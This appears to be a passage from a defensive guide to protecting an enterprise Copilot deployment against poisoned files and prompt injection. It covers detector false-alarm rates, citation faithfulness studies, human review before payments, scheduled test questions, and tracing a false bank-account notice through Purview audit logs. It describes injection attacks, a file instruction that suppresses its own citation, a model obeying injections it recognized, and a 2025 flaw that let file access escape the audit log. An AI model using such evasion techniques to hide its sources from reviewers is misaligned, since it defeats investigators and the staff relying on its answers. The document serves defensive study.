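Training the classifier on the new attacks can stop them, but it can also cause many more false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this with a detector for malicious pop-ups on web pages. Retraining cut the attacks' success rate from about 90 percent to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1 percent to 39 percent with one assistant and 77 percent with another. The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

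Using a stronger model as the judge has drawbacks too. It needs another model call for each passage, or 400,000 calls a day in the example company if it checks passages one at a time. When *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested current models as detectors on web pages, even Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which had the fewest false alarms of the leading models, flagged about 4 to 5 percent of harmless pages. On 20 percent of the pages in the same paper, another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, obeyed an injection while working even though it recognized that injection in a separate test. The software therefore has to act on a detection instead of trusting the assistant to do so.

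Microsoft calls both its classifiers and spotlighting probabilistic defenses, which make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out. It therefore adds deterministic defenses, which are fixed rules that stop a particular kind of harm whatever the model does. For example, Copilot blocks certain images and links that could carry data to an attacker, and Microsoft requires a person to start or approve sensitive actions such as sending an email.

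This is a sound defense against data theft, although EchoLeak and ReLeak got instructions past the classifiers and used routes out that the fixed rules didn't cover. It doesn't protect against a poisoned fact, because the false account number goes from a company file to a company employee, and a rule about data leaving the company doesn't apply.

### Three true alerts among four hundred

How many of a classifier's alerts are real depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on its detection rate. The example company's assistant retrieves 400,000 passages a day. Suppose 4 of them contain an attacker's instructions, and a classifier detects 80 percent of such passages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

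- True alerts: 4 × 0.80 = 3.2
- False alerts: 399,996 × 0.001 = about 400
- Share of alerts that are true: 3.2 ÷ 403.2 = 0.8 percent

So fewer than one alert in a hundred points to a real attack, even though the classifier labels 99.9 percent of all passages correctly. A perfect detection rate would hardly help, since it would add less than one true alert a day. The false-alarm rate matters far more, as the next table shows, assuming each review takes three minutes.

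| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share that are true | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 3.2 | 0.08% | 200 hours |
| 0.1% | 400 | 3.2 | 0.8% | 20 hours |
| 0.01% | 40 | 3.2 | 7% | 2 hours |
| 0.001% | 4 | 3.2 | 44% | 22 minutes |

Researchers have found the same effect with real detectors. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89 percent of one detector's alerts were correct when one text in ten was an attack, but only 7 percent were correct when one text in a thousand was. In the example company, one text in 100,000 is an attack. Because attacks are rare, *PromptShield* (2025), which presents an academic detector unrelated to Microsoft's product, argues that developers should care more about false alarms than about missed attacks.

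The assumed rate of 0.1 percent is optimistic. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a set of defenses tested on retrieved text flagged 5.7 percent of harmless cases, mostly text that resembles instructions, such as technical documentation about system commands. At that rate, the defenses would interfere with about 2,280 of the example company's 40,000 daily questions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied detectors that watch an assistant's actions instead of its documents. One flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless cases and 39 percent of difficult harmless ones. A company's index contains many difficult cases, including IT manuals, procedures and training slides about prompt injection.

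A small test can't confirm such a low rate either. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo texts. By a standard rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* trials means the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, so this result only supports a rate below about 0.9 percent. To support a claim of 0.1 percent, a company would need to run at least 3,000 varied passages of its own through the classifier without a false alarm.

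The assistant retrieves popular files many times a day, so 400 false alerts may come from only 50 or 60 files. If the software groups alerts by file and uses the content hash to remember what a reviewer has cleared, reviewers have less to check after the first few weeks. Misses also cluster by file. If all 4 poisoned passages come from one file, the classifier will probably catch all of them or none, and an 80 percent detection rate then means that one poisoned file in five gets through every time the assistant retrieves it.

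The second is where the scan takes place. The example company adds or changes 2,000 files a day. At ten passages each, a classifier in the intake gate would check 20,000 passages and raise about 20 false alerts, which one person could review in an hour. Scanning at intake takes a twentieth of the effort, but each file is checked only by the version of the classifier in use the day it arrived, so the company should rescan the whole index after each major update. A Copilot customer can't add such a gate to SharePoint.

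### Blocking, alerting and logging

Given these numbers, dropping a flagged passage is more practical than asking a person to review it. If the 400 false alarms fall on 400 different questions, 1 percent of the day's questions lose one passage out of ten, and most of the answers will be just as good. Refusing to answer whenever a passage is flagged would leave those 400 questions unanswered. Prompt Shields gives a separate result for each document, so an assistant the company built itself can remove the flagged passage and answer from the rest.

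Dropping a passage does harm if that passage was the only reliable source. The supplier register may contain sentences such as "Use only the account below and disregard earlier notices", which a classifier could easily mistake for an attack. Without the register, the assistant is more likely to rely on the contractor's notice. An attacker with editing rights could also cause this by adding a suspicious sentence to a genuine file, much as Eve made Copilot refuse to answer by marking her memo as confidential. For payment questions, the assistant should therefore tell the clerk that it couldn't use the register, and give no account number from anywhere else.

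A classifier flag alone should not trigger an alert to staff. For a self-built assistant, a reasonable rule would be to alert someone only if the flagged file is new or recently changed, many people can read it, and it concerns payments, access or personal data. If one false alarm in 50 meets all three conditions, staff receive 8 a day instead of 400. Defender's alerts for Copilot also combine several signals, but these are the user, network address and session, so the alerts are better suited to detecting stolen accounts than a contractor misusing their own access from their usual desk.

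The software should log every detection, including the ones that nobody reviews. Log entries take little storage, and if an employee later reports a wrong answer, they give the investigator a short list of suspicious files to start from. A developer new to Prompt Shields could annotate flagged passages for two or three weeks and count the false alarms before dropping any passages. The assistant is unprotected during that time, so the trial should run on a copy or with a small group of users.

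### A false notice contains no command

The four poisoned passages in the calculation all contained instructions. Passages containing only false facts would add no true alerts, however many there were. Every category of document attack that Microsoft lists for Prompt Shields is a command or an attempt to break the model's rules, and neither the contractor's plain notice nor Sharbat's file about the next chief executive fits that description.

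The notice does contain an instruction, something like "Please send future payments to the account below," but it is addressed to the clerk. Thousands of honest letters about changed bank details use the same sentence, so a classifier that learned to flag it would flag those too. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose that future defenses consider whom an instruction addresses and whether it fits the user's task. That might separate orders to the assistant from ordinary business requests, but it would also let the contractor's notice through, because the notice addresses the right person and fits the clerk's question.

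A "no attack" result from a classifier is therefore no evidence that a file is accurate, and an assistant shouldn't show it to users as a sign that the file is safe.

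## Reviewing citations and running test questions

A classifier can't detect that the contractor's notice is false, so someone has to check Copilot's answer against the facts. The answer normally includes a link to its source file, and Microsoft tells users they have "complete visibility" into the sources Copilot referenced. The link is a useful starting point, but it is weaker evidence than many readers assume.

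### What a citation proves

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The document must be among those the search retrieved, support the statement, and have influenced what the model wrote. A reader can check for support by opening the file but can't see whether it influenced the model, because a model can produce a statement from its training or from another passage and then link to any passage that looks similar. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

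None of the three conditions requires the document to be true. If Copilot takes the false account number from the contractor's notice and links to the notice, the citation meets all of them, and the clerk who opens the link finds the same number that Copilot gave.

A false answer can also cite a genuine file. The notice and the supplier register share the supplier's name and much of their wording, so Copilot might give the contractor's number and cite the register. Nobody seems to have tested this case, but experiments have shown that shared words can lead to a citation.

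Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 57 percent of cases when it was a relevant document that the first answer hadn't cited, and in 12 percent when it was a random one.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared the results with runs without planted words. In one case, the model correctly said Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article was still available. Citations moved like this for 9 to 15 percent of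 cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 3 percent on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model with extra training in finding correct answers did no better overall.

These rates show that a citation can point to a file that had no part in the answer. They come from deliberate tampering, so they don't measure how often Copilot cites the wrong file in normal use.

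### How often sources support the claims

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

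The method may make the models look worse than they are, because the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Other audits produced quite different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40 to 68 percent in three AI search engines, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions a benchmark on which research assistants scored between 78 and 94 percent. The definitions differ, and all these systems searched the public web, so none of the figures can replace a test on a company's own files.

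In a Bloomberg study, *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 55 employees used a workplace assistant for a month and asked about 4,000 questions. The researchers then tested two open models on about 500 of these, for which experts had named suitable sources. With ordinary instructions to cite, the smaller model cited at least one of the named sources in 52 percent of answers and the larger one in 73 percent. The experts' lists were incomplete, so some of the other answers may also have cited suitable sources. More seriously, 31 percent of the smaller model's answers and 18 percent of the larger one's contained a link to something the search hadn't retrieved.

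EvidenT, the team's remedy, has the model copy passages word for word from the retrieved documents. Software then compares each copy with its source in runs of five words and corrects the link or drops text that doesn't match. The model writes its answer from what remains. This raised the two models' scores to 77 and 93 percent and removed the links to unretrieved pages, but added about two seconds per answer. A company with its own assistant could add such a step to make wrong answers easier to trace. It would not stop the contractor's notice, because a false sentence would pass the check if the model copied it accurately.

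### Few readers open the source

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Citations increased people's trust, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other participants' questions. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10 percent.

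A smaller experiment suggests that asking people to judge accuracy isn't enough to make them check sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to assess answers from nine assistants. The students checked references most often with ChatGPT, where they hovered over them at a rate of about 22 percent and clicked at about 12 percent. People may check even less often outside the laboratory. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults, who clicked a source in Google's AI summary on 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary.

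A clerk about to send money has more reason to check an answer than someone browsing the web, but how much more often clerks do check is unclear. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review, reports that field studies of assistants provided by organizations are rare. If clerks checked one answer in ten at random, and Copilot gave the false account number ten times, the chance that nobody had opened the notice would be 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power). A clerk who did open it would see the same number there, which would appear to confirm the answer.

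The same review found that general warnings about AI mistakes have weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. So for accounts payable, "compare every account number with the supplier register" is probably better than "Copilot can make mistakes".

### A review before consequential actions

Staff won't review 40,000 answers a day, so the company should require a review only before someone uses an answer to move money, give a person access or do something that affects the company's legal position. Answers that staff pass on to customers can have legal effects. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

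The review has four steps:

1. **Open the source.** In Copilot Chat, the employee hovers over the citation, opens the file and finds the sentence that supports the answer. If the file doesn't contain it, or there is no citation, as when Eve's memo suppressed its own, the employee doesn't use the answer.
2. **Check the author, date and last editor.** Copilot's citation menu can show who contributed to the file, and SharePoint's version history shows when each person saved a change. The employee asks whether establishing this fact is part of that person's job.
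3. **Find a second, independent source.** This should be the official record where there is one, such as the supplier register, the access policy or the signed contract. A report that repeats the first file doesn't count, so Bob's report could not confirm Eve's figures.
4. **Report any mismatch.** The employee stops the action and writes to a named mailbox or ticket queue that someone monitors every working day. The report includes the question, the full answer, the time and the links. The employee leaves the file unchanged because investigators will need it.

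In the first step, finding the right sentence in a long file can take a while. Microsoft plans to add links that go directly to the relevant part, but its roadmap entry for *Deep citations in Copilot* (2025) still listed them as in development at the end of September 2026.

The citation menu also has an option to ask Copilot about the source, but this is a poor substitute for reading it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, in which people judged AI-generated answers about three articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had its three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. The third group accepted more answers and missed more of the errors. The paragraphs worked about as well as the full article and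 saved time, although the full text may be better for complex questions. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a neutral explanation might mislead less. But if a poisoned notice supplied a false account number, Copilot would probably base its explanation on that same notice.

### What the clerk would notice

Much of what the clerk sees in the review looks normal.

| Check | What looks normal | What should raise doubt |
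|---|---|---|
| Location | The link opens a company SharePoint file | The file is on a project site |
| Text | The notice gives the same number as Copilot | It asks for payments to go to a new account |
| Author | A regular company account | A contractor with no role in payments |
| Date | Recent, as a change notice should be | Newer than any change in the register |
| Second source | Copies elsewhere may repeat the new number | The register and old invoices show another number |

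The register is the most dependable warning. In a company of 4,000 people, the clerk may not recognize the contractor's name or know which project they work on. If the contractor had instead edited a genuine supplier file, the original author and location would look right, and the clerk would have to compare versions to find the changed digits.

A conflict with the register doesn't prove fraud, since a real change of bank would look the same until someone updated the record. The clerk should call the supplier on the phone number in the register and hold the payment until the supplier confirms the account. The review might take ten minutes, so reviewing 60 answers a day would take ten hours of work across the company.

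### Choosing test questions

The review starts only after an employee has received an answer. A test question with a known correct answer, which software asks on a schedule, could reveal the notice before the clerk needs to pay anyone. The procedure below is a proposal. It borrows the idea of expected sources from the test by Kabra and colleagues, who used them to compare systems rather than to watch for poisoned files.

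The company chooses its questions by the harm that a wrong answer could do. Suppose it selects 100 facts: the bank details of 60 suppliers, 20 facts about who may approve access and 20 about contracts. It asks about each from two accounts with different permissions, which makes 200 questions a day. Some of the records might look like this:

| Question | Account | Expected answer | Expected source |
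|---|---|---|---|
| Where do we send this supplier's payments? | Accounts payable | Account number in the register | Supplier register |
| Where do we send this supplier's payments? | Ordinary employee | No account number | None |
| Who approves administrator rights? | Ordinary employee | Head of IT security | Access policy |
| When can we end the warehouse lease? | Legal department | After six months' notice | Signed lease |

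The second record is the test most likely to detect the contractor's notice. An ordinary employee can't open the register but could open the project site before the administrator restricted it. Copilot therefore had no genuine document to compare with the false one, much as in Sharbat's test. Any account number in that answer should raise an alert. The accounts-payable test might still return the correct number because Copilot can also read the register in that test.

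Each question should start in a new chat. Microsoft lists Copilot's memory among its sources of information, so the administrator should turn memory off for the test accounts. The list of expected answers has to stay out of the shared index. Otherwise Copilot could find the correct number in the list, and the test would pass even if the notice was misleading everyone else. Few people should know the test questions, because an attacker who learned them could avoid those subjects.

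### Alerts from 200 questions a day

Copilot may word a correct answer differently every day, so comparing whole answers could produce close to 200 alerts. The software should extract and compare only the fact that matters, such as an account number, name or date. It should also accept more than one source where several are reliable.

The cited sources can also change by chance when the same query is repeated. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) studies this variation in AI search. Ouyang and Narechania also repeated their questions and found that the number of references was steady for some assistants and less steady for others. Neither study gives a rate for Copilot, so the company has to measure its own.

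The experts' ideal sources would be a poor starting point for alerts. At the rates that Kabra and colleagues found with ordinary prompting, the answers to 54 to 96 of the 200 questions would fail to cite an expected source on the first day. The company can instead run the questions for two weeks, have each fact's owner check the answers and sources, and then alert on changes from the approved results. This check is necessary because the index may already contain a poisoned file.

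The rates in the next table are invented. In a year of 250 working days, each fact changes once and its source file moves or gets replaced twice. By chance, 2 percent of answers contain a different fact and 10 percent cite an unapproved source. After any change, the software repeats the question twice. It raises an alert if at least one repeat confirms a changed answer, or if both repeats confirm a changed source.

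| Cause | Changes on the first run each day | Alerts after repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The fact really changed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Someone moved or replaced the source | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance variation in the answer | 4 | 0.2 |
| Chance variation in the source | 20 | 0.2 |
| Total | 26.4 | 2.8 |

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the repeats reduce the daily work from more than four hours to about half an hour. Most of the remaining alerts come from ordinary document updates. The owner of a fact can prevent many of these alerts by updating the expected answer whenever the official record changes. The software should never copy a new expected answer from the document that Copilot cites, because a false update would then become the standard for later tests.

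The calculation assumes the repeats are independent, which is too optimistic for a question with two equally good sources. The answer to such a question might change its citation every other day until someone approves both files.

Repeating the questions makes detection slightly slower. If the notice changed the answer in 60 percent of runs, one question asked daily would raise an alert on about half of days and would have an 88 percent chance of raising one within three days.

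The type of change helps the person who receives the alert work out the cause. If the answer changes but the source doesn't, someone may have edited a trusted file. If only the source changes, the search tool is now citing a new file, which may be harmless but is worth checking. The contractor's notice would change both the account number and the source. The reviewer then follows the same four steps as the clerk, and can run the question again after any cleanup.

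### Suppliers and mailboxes outside the test

The clerk asked about the payment a week after the contractor saved the notice, so a daily test would probably have exposed the notice in time, but only if the test covered that supplier. If the company has 2,000 suppliers, a fixed list of 60 covers 3 percent of them. The largest 60 may receive most of the money, but a contractor could choose a smaller supplier to avoid attention.

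The company could keep 40 suppliers on the daily list and rotate the remaining 1,960 through the other 20 places, testing each one every 98 working days. The expected numbers can come directly from the payment system, so nobody has to write them by hand. For the suppliers in the rotation, the software would compare only the answer, because nobody has approved a list of sources. The rotation is too slow to protect the first payment after an attack, but it could find a false notice that had been misleading staff for months.

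Test accounts also can't access the clerk's mailbox or anything colleagues have shared with the clerk alone. If an attacker emails the false number to one clerk, all 200 questions can return the expected answers while that clerk still gets the wrong one. In that case, the company has to rely on the rule on external email and the check against the register before payment.

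## Tracing an answer to its sources through the logs

When the clerk reports a wrong account number, the investigator starts with the question, the answer, the time and the links, which lead only to the files Copilot cited. Microsoft 365 also logs each exchange in an audit record that lists the user, the time and the resources Copilot accessed. The investigator can use this record to find out who wrote the false text and which other employees may have received it.

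In the example company, the contractor saved the notice at 10:14 on 3 March, and the clerk asked about the payment at 14:32 on 10 March.

### Finding the exchange

The audit records are in Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for compliance and investigations. An investigator needs the Audit Logs role or its view-only version to search them. The investigator selects the clerk's account and the activity "Interacted with Copilot", then sets the search to cover about an hour before and after the reported time. Purview uses Coordinated Universal Time, so for a company in Berlin the clerk's question would appear at 13:32.

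New audit records from core services such as SharePoint usually appear within 60 to 90 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Search the audit log*. Records from other services can take longer, and Microsoft doesn't guarantee a time. If a search on the day of the report finds nothing, the investigator should repeat it the next day before concluding that the record is missing.

If the clerk asked several questions within a few minutes, the AppHost field can narrow the choice. Its value is "BizChat" for Copilot Chat and "Word" for Copilot in Word.

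### Reading the audit record

The most important field is AccessedResources, which lists the items Copilot accessed for the answer. Microsoft records the other four fields in the table for each of those items.

| Field | What it records | What it can tell the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| AccessedResources | Each file, email or other item, with its name, address and identifiers | Whether Copilot accessed the notice, even if the answer didn't cite it |
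| SensitivityLabelId | The item's sensitivity label | Whether Copilot read a file that someone had labeled "Unverified", which the DLP policy should have blocked |
| PolicyDetails | Any policy that blocked or restricted access | Whether a policy kept Copilot from reading the supplier register |
| Status | Whether Copilot's action on the item succeeded | Whether Copilot tried to read the register and failed |
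| XPIADetected | Whether Microsoft's classifier detected an injection in the item | Whether the file may contain a command |

The investigator may be able to tell from the PolicyDetails and Status fields why Copilot retrieved nothing that conflicted with the notice. If Copilot couldn't read the register, the notice may have been its only source for an account number. The investigator then has to correct a policy or permission as well as deal with the false file.

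XPIADetected should be false for the contractor's plain notice, so a false value doesn't show that a file is safe. The schema in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* doesn't include PolicyDetails, Status or XPIADetected, so a script that reads exported records should treat these fields as "unknown" rather than false when they're missing.

One of the sample records in the same overview comes from Copilot in Word. Its AccessedResources list is empty, and the file the user had open appears in the Contexts field instead. A search for a poisoned file therefore has to cover both fields. If the AISystemPlugin field contains "BingWebSearch", Copilot also searched the web, and the false number may have come from outside the company.

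AccessedResources should include files that Copilot read but didn't cite, which helps when a poisoned file suppresses its own citation, as Eve's memo did. But Copilot can access a file without using its text, so proving that the notice caused the answer requires further tests.

### Getting the question and answer

The audit record contains ID numbers for the question and answer but not their text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says Microsoft designed the log this way for privacy and security. Employees' questions can contain confidential information, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could otherwise read them all. One Microsoft guide says the audit log captures prompts and responses, but this wording seems imprecise.

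Microsoft stores the text in a hidden folder in each user's mailbox, which investigators can search with eDiscovery. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, describes the method:

1. Someone with the eDiscovery Manager role creates a case and a search, and adds the clerk's mailbox as a source.
2. They set the condition "Item class contains any of Copilot activity" and limit the dates to 10 March.
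3. They turn on HTML transcripts, which put each question together with its answer.
4. If they search for a keyword, they also include the full conversation. This adds messages from the same Copilot exchange up to 12 hours before and after each match.
5. They can include linked files, which adds the SharePoint and OneDrive documents that the messages refer to. This makes the export larger and slower.

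The options in the last three steps are premium features. Activity explorer in Purview may be quicker for a single exchange. It shows the question and answer to members of the Content Explorer Content Viewer group. A developer can also use Microsoft's aiInteractionHistory interface. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* (2026) describes a script that uses this interface to retrieve a user's Copilot interactions from the past month.

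The mailbox copy can also help check the audit record. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* found that it now includes a list of the files Copilot consulted. If the notice appears in one list but not the other, the investigator should keep both versions and treat the shorter list as incomplete.

### Finding who wrote the text

AccessedResources gives the notice's address and a ListItemUniqueId, SharePoint's identifier for the item. The identifier is more dependable than the file name, since other sites may have files with the same name. The investigator uses these details to look up what people did with the file. In PowerShell, the first search could be:

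`Search-UnifiedAuditLog -StartDate 03/03/2026 -EndDate 03/11/2026 -RecordType SharePointFileOperation`

This returns actions on all SharePoint files in the period, so the investigator then filters the results for the notice. Each search accepts only one record type, so the investigator runs a second search with `SharePointSharingOperation` to see whether anyone shared the notice. For searches in the Purview portal, Microsoft advises putting an asterisk before a file name to find all activity on that file.

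The investigator then compares these records with SharePoint's version history and with sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's identity service. The combined timeline might look like this:

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:02 | Entra | The contractor's account signs in from its usual device |
| 3 March, 10:14 | SharePoint | The contractor saves version 1 of the notice |
| 6 March, 09:40 | SharePoint | A colleague corrects a spelling mistake and saves version 2 |
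| 10 March, 14:32 | Copilot | The clerk asks about the payment, and Copilot accesses the notice |

SharePoint now lists the colleague as the last editor, but version 1 already contains the false account number, so the contractor's account introduced it. If the number had first appeared in version 2, investigators would have looked into the colleague instead.

The sign-in records help distinguish a dishonest contractor from an outsider who stole the contractor's password. Splunk's examples show the region, the device and whether the company manages it. Microsoft says Copilot's own audit records don't identify the device. A sign-in from an unfamiliar country would suggest a stolen account, while a normal sign-in would fit either explanation. The contractor may also have copied the number from somewhere in good faith, so the investigator should search for older files and emails that contain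 it.

The documented audit fields don't include the version of the file that Copilot read. If the contractor had replaced the false number on 11 March, the current file would look harmless, and the investigator would have to open the version that existed when the clerk asked the question. A company can prepare for this by applying a retention label to files that Copilot refers to. Microsoft says the label keeps the exact version of the file that existed when Copilot referred to it.

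### Finding everyone else affected

The clerk may be one of many people who received the false number. To find the others, the investigator searches all Copilot records since 3 March for the notice. Purview's keyword box can't do this, because it doesn't search the detailed part of each record, which contains AccessedResources. Microsoft tells customers to export the records and filter them offline.

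The example company has 40,000 Copilot exchanges a day, or about 240,000 over the six working days from 3 to 10 March. One export can hold 50,000 records with Audit (Standard), the basic version of Purview's audit service, or 100,000 with Audit (Premium). Microsoft warns that a larger search produces an incomplete file. *Search the audit log* lists a limit of 500,000 rows for Premium, but it appears to be older, so the lower figure is safer for planning. Exporting each day separately stays within even the 50,000-record limit.

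Searches in PowerShell have a similar limit. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Search-UnifiedAuditLog Updated to Make Large Searches Easier to Manage* (2026), one search can return up to 50,000 records, in pages of 5,000. If the property `moreRecordsAvailable` is still true on the last record, the search has missed some. The results also contain duplicates, which the investigator has to remove before counting anything. In the site's test, removing them reduced 54,127 records to 48,541. For larger searches, the site used Microsoft's AuditLogQuery interface and once retrieved almost half a million records.

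Opening the export in Excel can also drop fields. Excel's import tool looks for fields only in the first 1,000 rows, so a field that first appears later gets no column. A rare field such as PolicyDetails could be lost this way.

A company that already sends its logs to a security product can avoid the exports. Sentinel, Microsoft's log-analysis service, has a table for Copilot records, and one query there can cover the whole period. Microsoft Defender offers a similar search through its CloudAppEvents table. That table also lacks the text of questions and answers, as Lepakshi (2025) notes in *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR*.

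Suppose the search finds 31 exchanges in which Copilot accessed the notice, involving 14 people, all in accounts payable. The investigator also uses eDiscovery to search the text of Copilot's answers for the false account number, with and without spaces between the digits, and finds 25 answers. The audit records list the notice for 24 of them.

The audit record for the other answer lists a payment checklist, into which a colleague had pasted the number from an earlier Copilot answer. Like Bob's report with Eve's figures, the checklist is now a second false source, so the investigator has to search the records for it as well. In other cases, Copilot may have repeated the number from an earlier message in the same chat or from its saved memory of the user.

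In the other seven exchanges, Copilot accessed the notice but didn't give the false number. The investigator should still contact those employees, because they may have followed a link to the notice. Finance should also check every payment to the false account since 3 March, which would reveal losses even where the Copilot records are incomplete.

### Comparing wrong answers with ordinary ones

So far, the investigator has known which file to look for. Often, though, the records of the wrong answers will list 50 or more files, with none obviously the cause. A file that caused the wrong answers should appear in their records much more often than in the records of other answers.

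The investigator compares the 25 answers that contain the false number with 500 others chosen at random from accounts payable in the same six days (the counts are invented). The audit records are enough for this, so nobody has to read the 500 questions.

| File | In 25 wrong answers | In 500 ordinary answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's notice | 24 (96%) | 2 (0.4%) | 240 |
| Staff handbook | 20 (80%) | 300 (60%) | 1.3 |

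The ratio divides a file's share of the wrong answers by its share of the ordinary ones:

- Notice: (24 ÷ 25) ÷ (2 ÷ 500) = 0.96 ÷ 0.004 = 240
- Handbook: (20 ÷ 25) ÷ (300 ÷ 500) = 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = about 1.3

The notice should be the first file to examine, because it appears 240 times as often in wrong answers as in ordinary ones. The handbook appears in almost as many wrong answers as the notice, but Copilot retrieves it for most questions in this department, so its presence is only weak evidence that it caused the errors.

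All the wrong answers concern the same supplier, so genuine files about that supplier will also have high ratios. If the supplier's latest invoice appears in 22 of the wrong answers and 5 of the ordinary ones, the invoice's ratio is 88. The notice's ratio of 240 therefore doesn't mean the odds are 240 to 1 that it caused the errors.

The investigator can separate the notice from the invoice by comparing the wrong answers with correct answers about the same supplier. Suppose there are ten correct answers from the same week, nine with the invoice and one with the notice. The invoice's ratio falls to about 1, while the notice's is still 9.6. Ten answers are too few for a precise figure, but the invoice no longer looks suspicious.

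Small counts also make the first ratio unstable. The notice's ratio would be 480 if it had appeared in one ordinary answer instead of two, and 160 if it had appeared in three. A file that appears in one wrong answer and no ordinary ones has no ratio, because the calculation would divide by zero. The investigator should therefore look first at files that appear in several wrong answers, then sort those by ratio.

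The method also requires the investigator to find the wrong answers by searching Copilot's text for the false number. If the investigator instead chose answers because their records listed the notice, the notice would appear in all of them whether or not it had caused anything.

### How long the records last

How far back these searches can go depends on the license of the person who performed the action.

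| Record | Default retention |
|---|---|
| SharePoint, OneDrive, Exchange and Entra activity by a user with an E5 license or audit add-on | One year |
| The same activity by anyone else, including guests | 180 days |
| Copilot exchanges | Apparently 180 days, even with E5 |
| Text of Copilot questions and answers | No fixed period; depends on the user's deletions and the company's retention policies |

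Microsoft's one-year retention rule covers four listed services and doesn't name Copilot. Copilot records belong to a separate service category, "Copilot", so they are presumably kept for the 180 days that apply to everything else.

If the clerk has an E5 license and the contractor a cheaper one, the record of the contractor saving the notice would expire after 180 days, half a year sooner than a similar record for the clerk. If the company discovered the notice on 30 September, 211 days after the contractor saved it, the records of that save and of the first month of Copilot exchanges would be gone. The investigator might still learn the author and date from SharePoint's version history.

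A customer with Audit (Premium) can create a policy that keeps Copilot records for a year. Keeping them for three to ten years requires another add-on for each user. Microsoft says policy changes don't affect existing records, so the company has to create the policy before an incident. It can also export the records regularly to a separate log system.

Keeping logs longer creates a legal risk. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, the law firm Redgrave points out that opponents in a lawsuit could demand files because the records show that Copilot accessed them. A year seems a reasonable compromise for a company that wants to trace errors that are slow to surface, but its lawyers should agree to the period.

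The mailbox copies can disappear sooner, because a user can start their removal by deleting the Copilot chat. Microsoft says that under a retention policy the messages remain searchable until the system permanently deletes them. The investigator should therefore preserve the relevant mailboxes and files before cleanup starts.

### The 2025 gap in the audit log

All these searches depend on the audit record listing every file that Copilot accessed, and until August 2025 it sometimes didn't. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring, noticed that Copilot could summarize a file without the log showing which file it had used.

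Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that Korman could make this happen on purpose by asking Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it. It also happened by chance, which is how he discovered it while testing a product that relied on the log. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, had reported the problem to Microsoft a year earlier.

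Microsoft doesn't seem to have published the cause. Leaving out the link also removed the file from the record, so the logging software may have built its list of files from the links in the answer, but this is a guess.

Korman reported the problem immediately and saw Copilot's behavior change by 10 July. Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. It rated the flaw "important" but didn't give it a CVE number, the usual identifier for a publicly listed vulnerability. On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to notify customers.

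Customers needed to know that their existing records might be incomplete, particularly if they had relied on them in an investigation or were legally required to keep them. Microsoft argued that customers didn't have to do anything because it would install the fix itself, but that is true only of future records. Korman's criticism is fair on this point, even though his company sells monitoring products.

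The gap could also have helped someone who poisoned a file. Korman gave his instruction as the user, while Eve's memo contained a similar instruction not to cite the memo. If an instruction inside a file had the same effect on the log, a poisoned file could have stayed hidden from both the reader and the investigator. Nobody seems to have tested this.

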